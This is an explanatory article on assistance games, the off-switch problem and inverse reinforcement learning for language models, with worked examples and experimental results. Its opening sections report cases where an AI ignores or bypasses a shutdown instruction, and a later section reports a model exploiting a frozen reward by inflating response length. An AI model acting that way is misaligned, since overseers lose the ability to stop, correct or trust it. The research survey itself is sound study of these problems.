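A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still ignore the off switch if one of its other assumptions is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ, so when θ is 1, it ignores the instruction to shut down and loses 50 points. This happens 5% of the time, giving an expected loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the highest possible reward of 2 points.

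Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction raises the achievable average to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, the faulty version will do so, and the average is negative again. Carey argues that people need an off switch mainly for cases where everything else has failed, and a guarantee that requires a correct prior and reward function doesn't cover those cases. A similar problem arises when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell shows that the robot can then go on choosing worse actions indefinitely.

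Even a correct model doesn't guarantee deference if the machine knows something that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant can see which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

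| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 points if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the person is rational and the assistant shares their goals. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

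*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed, neither of which is easy to guarantee outside a laboratory.

### What if there is no single reward to learn?

In the original assistance game, there is one θ, the person knows it, and it never changes. Spizzirri, whose objection to putting all values on one scale came up earlier, argues that learning through interaction doesn't avoid the problem. The robot is uncertain about which utility function the person has, but not about whether they have one. Spizzirri gives the example of a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. If these values have no common measure, there are no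 correct weights for the system to discover.

Values can also change their meaning, as consent did in Spizzirri's earlier example. Transparency could do the same once a system can give explanations that are clear and convincing but not honest about how it reached its decisions.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that the machine never has to settle on a final answer, because it keeps a range of possible rewards and updates their probabilities as it learns. This answers part of the objection, since Spizzirri mainly objects to a specification that has stopped updating. But updating towards a fixed θ doesn't help if θ itself changes, as it did for the drone pilot who relaxed.

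*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows θ to change in every round. The person sees the current θ and acts. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then observes the reward. The method guarantees that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same. The method works with changing preferences because the assistant learns how to respond to each human action, and the same response rule can keep working when θ changes.

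However, the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if preferences change in response to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore does not cover Spizzirri's companion, which users come to trust so much that they approve things they would once have refused.

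Another response is to give up the single utility function. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let a person have several utilities and decline to choose between options. In their simulated example, one option scores 9.5 on the first utility and 3.1 on the second. The person prefers it to an option that scores 7.3 and 1.8, but can't rank it against one that scores 9.1 and 8.9. From 100 choices of this kind, their method recovered two utilities that explained the data.

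If a machine forces this person to pick one option, they may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the person will then look irrational to a machine that assumes a single utility function. By the logic of the off-switch game, that machine has less reason to defer to the person, even though the person has made no mistake.

The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also keeps values separate, but assumes that each person combines them in a weighted sum. Someone first names the values that matter in a task. The method then learns a separate reward for each value and each person's weights. Two people can therefore agree on which routes are safe but disagree on how much safety matters. The researchers tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes through a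 road network based on Shanghai's. In the second, the values were correlated, which made people's weights harder to learn.

Separate rewards make it easier to see what the machine has learned, but the weighted sum puts them back on one scale. It also can't represent some reasonable preferences. In the earlier example, the coffee shop scored 10 for coffee and 0 for company, and the social club scored the reverse. If the diner scored 4 for each, someone who wanted a little of both might still choose it. But no weighted sum would rank the diner first, because when the weights add up to one, the diner's total is 4 and either the coffee shop's or the club's is at least 5.

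Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually do one thing. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision doesn't scale. How much this matters depends on the job. An assistant choosing a place for lunch can ask about the few options the person hasn't ranked, while a system moderating millions of posts a day has to make most of its decisions without asking.

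## What does inverse reinforcement learning do for language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each reply takes hundreds of decisions. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, starting with the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so the learner always knows what state a different token would have led to. The demonstrations are good answers to prompts. People usually write them, although Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a stronger model sometimes does. Some methods instead treat the whole response as a single action and give it a single reward.

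### Fine-tuning already infers a reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations by making the demonstrated tokens more probable. This fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, and in *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that it also solves an IRL problem. With no discounting and no extra penalty on rewards, it has the same objective as inverse soft Q-learning, a method that assumes the choice rule of maximum-entropy IRL and searches for the long-run values Q that best explain the demonstrations.

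The reward implied by a set of long-run values is Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding token a. Inverse soft Q-learning adds this up over a demonstration and subtracts V(s₀), the value of the prompt. The choice rule makes Q(s, a) equal to ln P(a | s) + V(s), so each token contributes

ln P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The V terms of neighbouring tokens cancel. V is zero at the end of the text, and the subtraction removes V(s₀). This leaves the sum of ln P(a | s), which fine-tuning maximises.

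The inferred reward is ambiguous, like any reward inferred from one environment. As with the trips to the café, the logarithms of the observed frequencies fit perfectly, and so does any potential shaping of them. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every sequence of tokens produces a different text, so the state already records the action that led to it. However, shaping is harmless when a machine compares complete answers to the same prompt.

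An explicit reward still has uses that a fine-tuned model doesn't. Designers can use it to score several answers and pick the best, and they may be able to inspect it. They can also add to it. *rePIRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards for reasoning, suggests adding a penalty for long-winded reasoning to the recovered reward, so that training shortens the reasoning without making the answers worse.

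A reward also lets the model train on its own text. Fine-tuning on demonstrations only trains it to continue an expert's text, so one early mistake can lead to situations the demonstrations don't cover. Zeng and colleagues cite an older result that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the response's length. They also cite a newer result that this kind of fine-tuning, known as behavioural cloning, need not get worse with length if the optimisation is exact, which it isn't for neural networks.

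In their own test, Zeng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that its developers had already fine-tuned on a set of demonstrations. They trained a reward model to score those demonstrations above the language model's own answers, trained the language model on that reward, and repeated the process. The language model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. A competing method without an explicit reward reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29.

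### A reward for every token

Li and colleagues recover a reward directly from the fine-tuned model. The obvious choice is the logarithm of each token's probability, but this is never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, ten tokens score −2.2 and twenty score −4.5, and a model that maximises the total learns to stop early. The researchers therefore subtract the same quantity for a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

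reward = ln P_final(a | s) − ln P_halfway(a | s)

A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example, a correct overtime calculation was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere, so it can be used to locate an error within an answer.

They fine-tuned four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the new models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions. The new models won between 55% and 67% of the time in all 12 comparisons. Models trained without the halfway copy won between 40% and 51% of the time, and did worse than the fine-tuned models in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

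The second result is awkward for the IRL interpretation. The reward that explains the demonstrations is the logarithm of the final probability, but maximising it made the models worse. The reward that worked instead measures what changed during the second half of training. It may also favour long answers, since its average over the fine-tuned model's own text can't be negative.

Li and colleagues also prove that training on an approximate reward improves the true one if the measured gain exceeds twice the number of tokens times the largest error per token. For a response of 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the gain has to exceed 4. Nobody knows the largest error for a real model, so the theorem can't be used to guarantee that a particular training run improves the true reward.

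### PARED: a reward from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, chose a reward that people can read. Their method, PARED, gives one reward to each response and describes the response with just eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, scores out of ten
- the shares of five topics, which an algorithm finds from word statistics
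- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A discriminator then learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses. It computes

D = σ(w·z + b)

The vector z contains the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair, 44 terms in all. The weights w and the constant b are estimated from the data, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. D is the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, and the reward is ln D.

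Suppose the discriminator's only input is whether a response is long. If 60% of the demonstrations are long but only 20% of the model's responses are, the best estimate of D for a long response is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For a short one it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 0.33. The rewards are −0.29 and −1.10, so the model learns to write longer responses. Once 60% of its responses are long, D is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69 for both kinds. If it overshoots to 90%, short responses get the higher reward.

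This reward therefore measures the remaining difference between the model and the demonstrations. The reward becomes constant when imitation succeeds, which is a degenerate solution in the sense used earlier. It also can't capture anything the features omit, such as whether an answer is true, unless the helpfulness score happens to reflect it.

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and Wiliński and colleagues used a separate discriminator for each audience. They first used the reward to choose among 16 responses from another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judge, preferred the chosen response to a random one 58% of the time, excluding ties. The figure was 63% for children and 54% for adults, and the adult result could be due to chance.

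The gain was small even though, across both audiences, the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS-20B response 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both responses, one with the demonstration instructions and one with neutral ones, the figure dropped to 67.6%. The discriminator had apparently learned in large part to recognise which model had written a response.

They then used PARED to train two small models, refitting the discriminator as the models changed. One baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores without using the demonstrations. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to its original version.

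| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO only | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |

Applying PARED after fine-tuning improved both models, so the demonstrations contained something that fine-tuning had not extracted. On Qwen, this combination beat every baseline. Gemma did much better by maximising the two scores than with PARED, so using feature weights inferred from the demonstrations is not always an advantage. Without fine-tuning first, PARED did worse on Qwen than fine-tuning with 4,000 demonstrations, but better with 500 (64.6% against 57.9%).

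The gain on Qwen may not come from closer imitation. During the PARED stage after fine-tuning, the distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled, yet the judge rated the responses higher. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be responding partly to style or length.

### What happens when the reward stops updating

In the experiment most revealing for alignment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. The frozen reward gave positive weight to length, and the fine-tuned Qwen model exploited this. Its average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward ranked a random demonstration above a random response from the model less than 8% of the time. The judge preferred the model to its original version in 58.1% of cases, down from 79.0% before this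 training began.

With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. Removing length from the features also prevented the failure, and a frozen reward then did almost as well as an updated one (83.7% against 84.6%). The researchers could see from the readable weights which feature the model was exploiting, which would have been harder to see in a reward with millions of parameters.

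But refitting works only while there are demonstrations to compare with. The original argument for IRL was that a reward could guide a machine in situations where nobody had shown it what to do, and there the machine would have to rely on a frozen reward.

### A critic that learns alongside the model

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a much less restricted reward to teach reasoning from answers alone, without an automatic checker. Fine-tuning is hard to apply here because the demonstrations give answers without reasoning, and the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. IRL is easier to apply because its reward only has to score the answer.

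One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it is given that answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Each gets a fixed reward for a tie. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it should declare one unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's, so it doesn't have to guess once the two answers are equally good. The critic is also trained on old answers so that it can still recognize mistakes the policy has stopped making.

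Cai and colleagues tested this on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Best rival" is the best other method that had no checker.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best rival | Critic | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
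| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, the model also learned to try combinations, identify wrong ones and backtrack, although none of the demonstrations showed this. In poetry, where there is no correct answer to check against, GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's poems above the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning.

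These gains are larger than PARED's, and on harder tasks, but the reward is a language model's judgment, so nobody can read off the reward's weights. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable critic as future work. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because when a problem has one right answer, matching the expert's answer means being correct. A model could match a person's answers to moral questions without sharing their values.

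### Imitation is not a test of values

All these experiments measure how well a model imitates its demonstrations or scores on a task. None compares a recovered reward with the values of the people who wrote the demonstrations, and the demonstrations in the PARED experiments weren't written by people. PARED also starts with helpfulness and harmlessness as features, which another AI scores, so most of the moral content was there before the inference began.

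Zeng and colleagues come closest to testing the reward itself. They measured how often reward models agreed with known preferences between pairs of answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward learned from preferences alone was right 71.2% of the time on average, and adding demonstrations raised this to 72.6%. The improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on safety questions barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.0%.

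Safety under strong optimisation has also been tested only with the frozen version of PARED, which failed after 1,250 training steps on a small model. Refitting stopped the shortcut the model had found, but Wiliński and colleagues do not claim that it would stop others. Zeng and colleagues still list reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, among the field's open problems.

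### How developers specify behaviour now

Leading developers write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic also guides its models with a written "constitution", the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring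 new training methods.

This is close to what IRL's proponents hoped to avoid, although a developer writes principles in ordinary language and doesn't have to turn them into numbers. The standard training that Zeng and colleagues describe combines fine-tuning on demonstrations, RLHF and, for mathematics and programming, rewards from automatic checkers. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of IRL, and so is the usual way RLHF learns a reward from preferences, which applies the Boltzmann rule to a choice between two answers. Researchers have also tried adding a step that recovers a separate reward from demonstrations, on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

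OpenAI's reason for the revision is nevertheless close to Russell's argument for learning from behaviour. Instructions can't cover every situation, so a model needs to understand what people intend and value. Newsroom America describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand people's preferences. The model has to infer those preferences within each conversation, using its own judgement, and doesn't produce a reward function that anyone could inspect.
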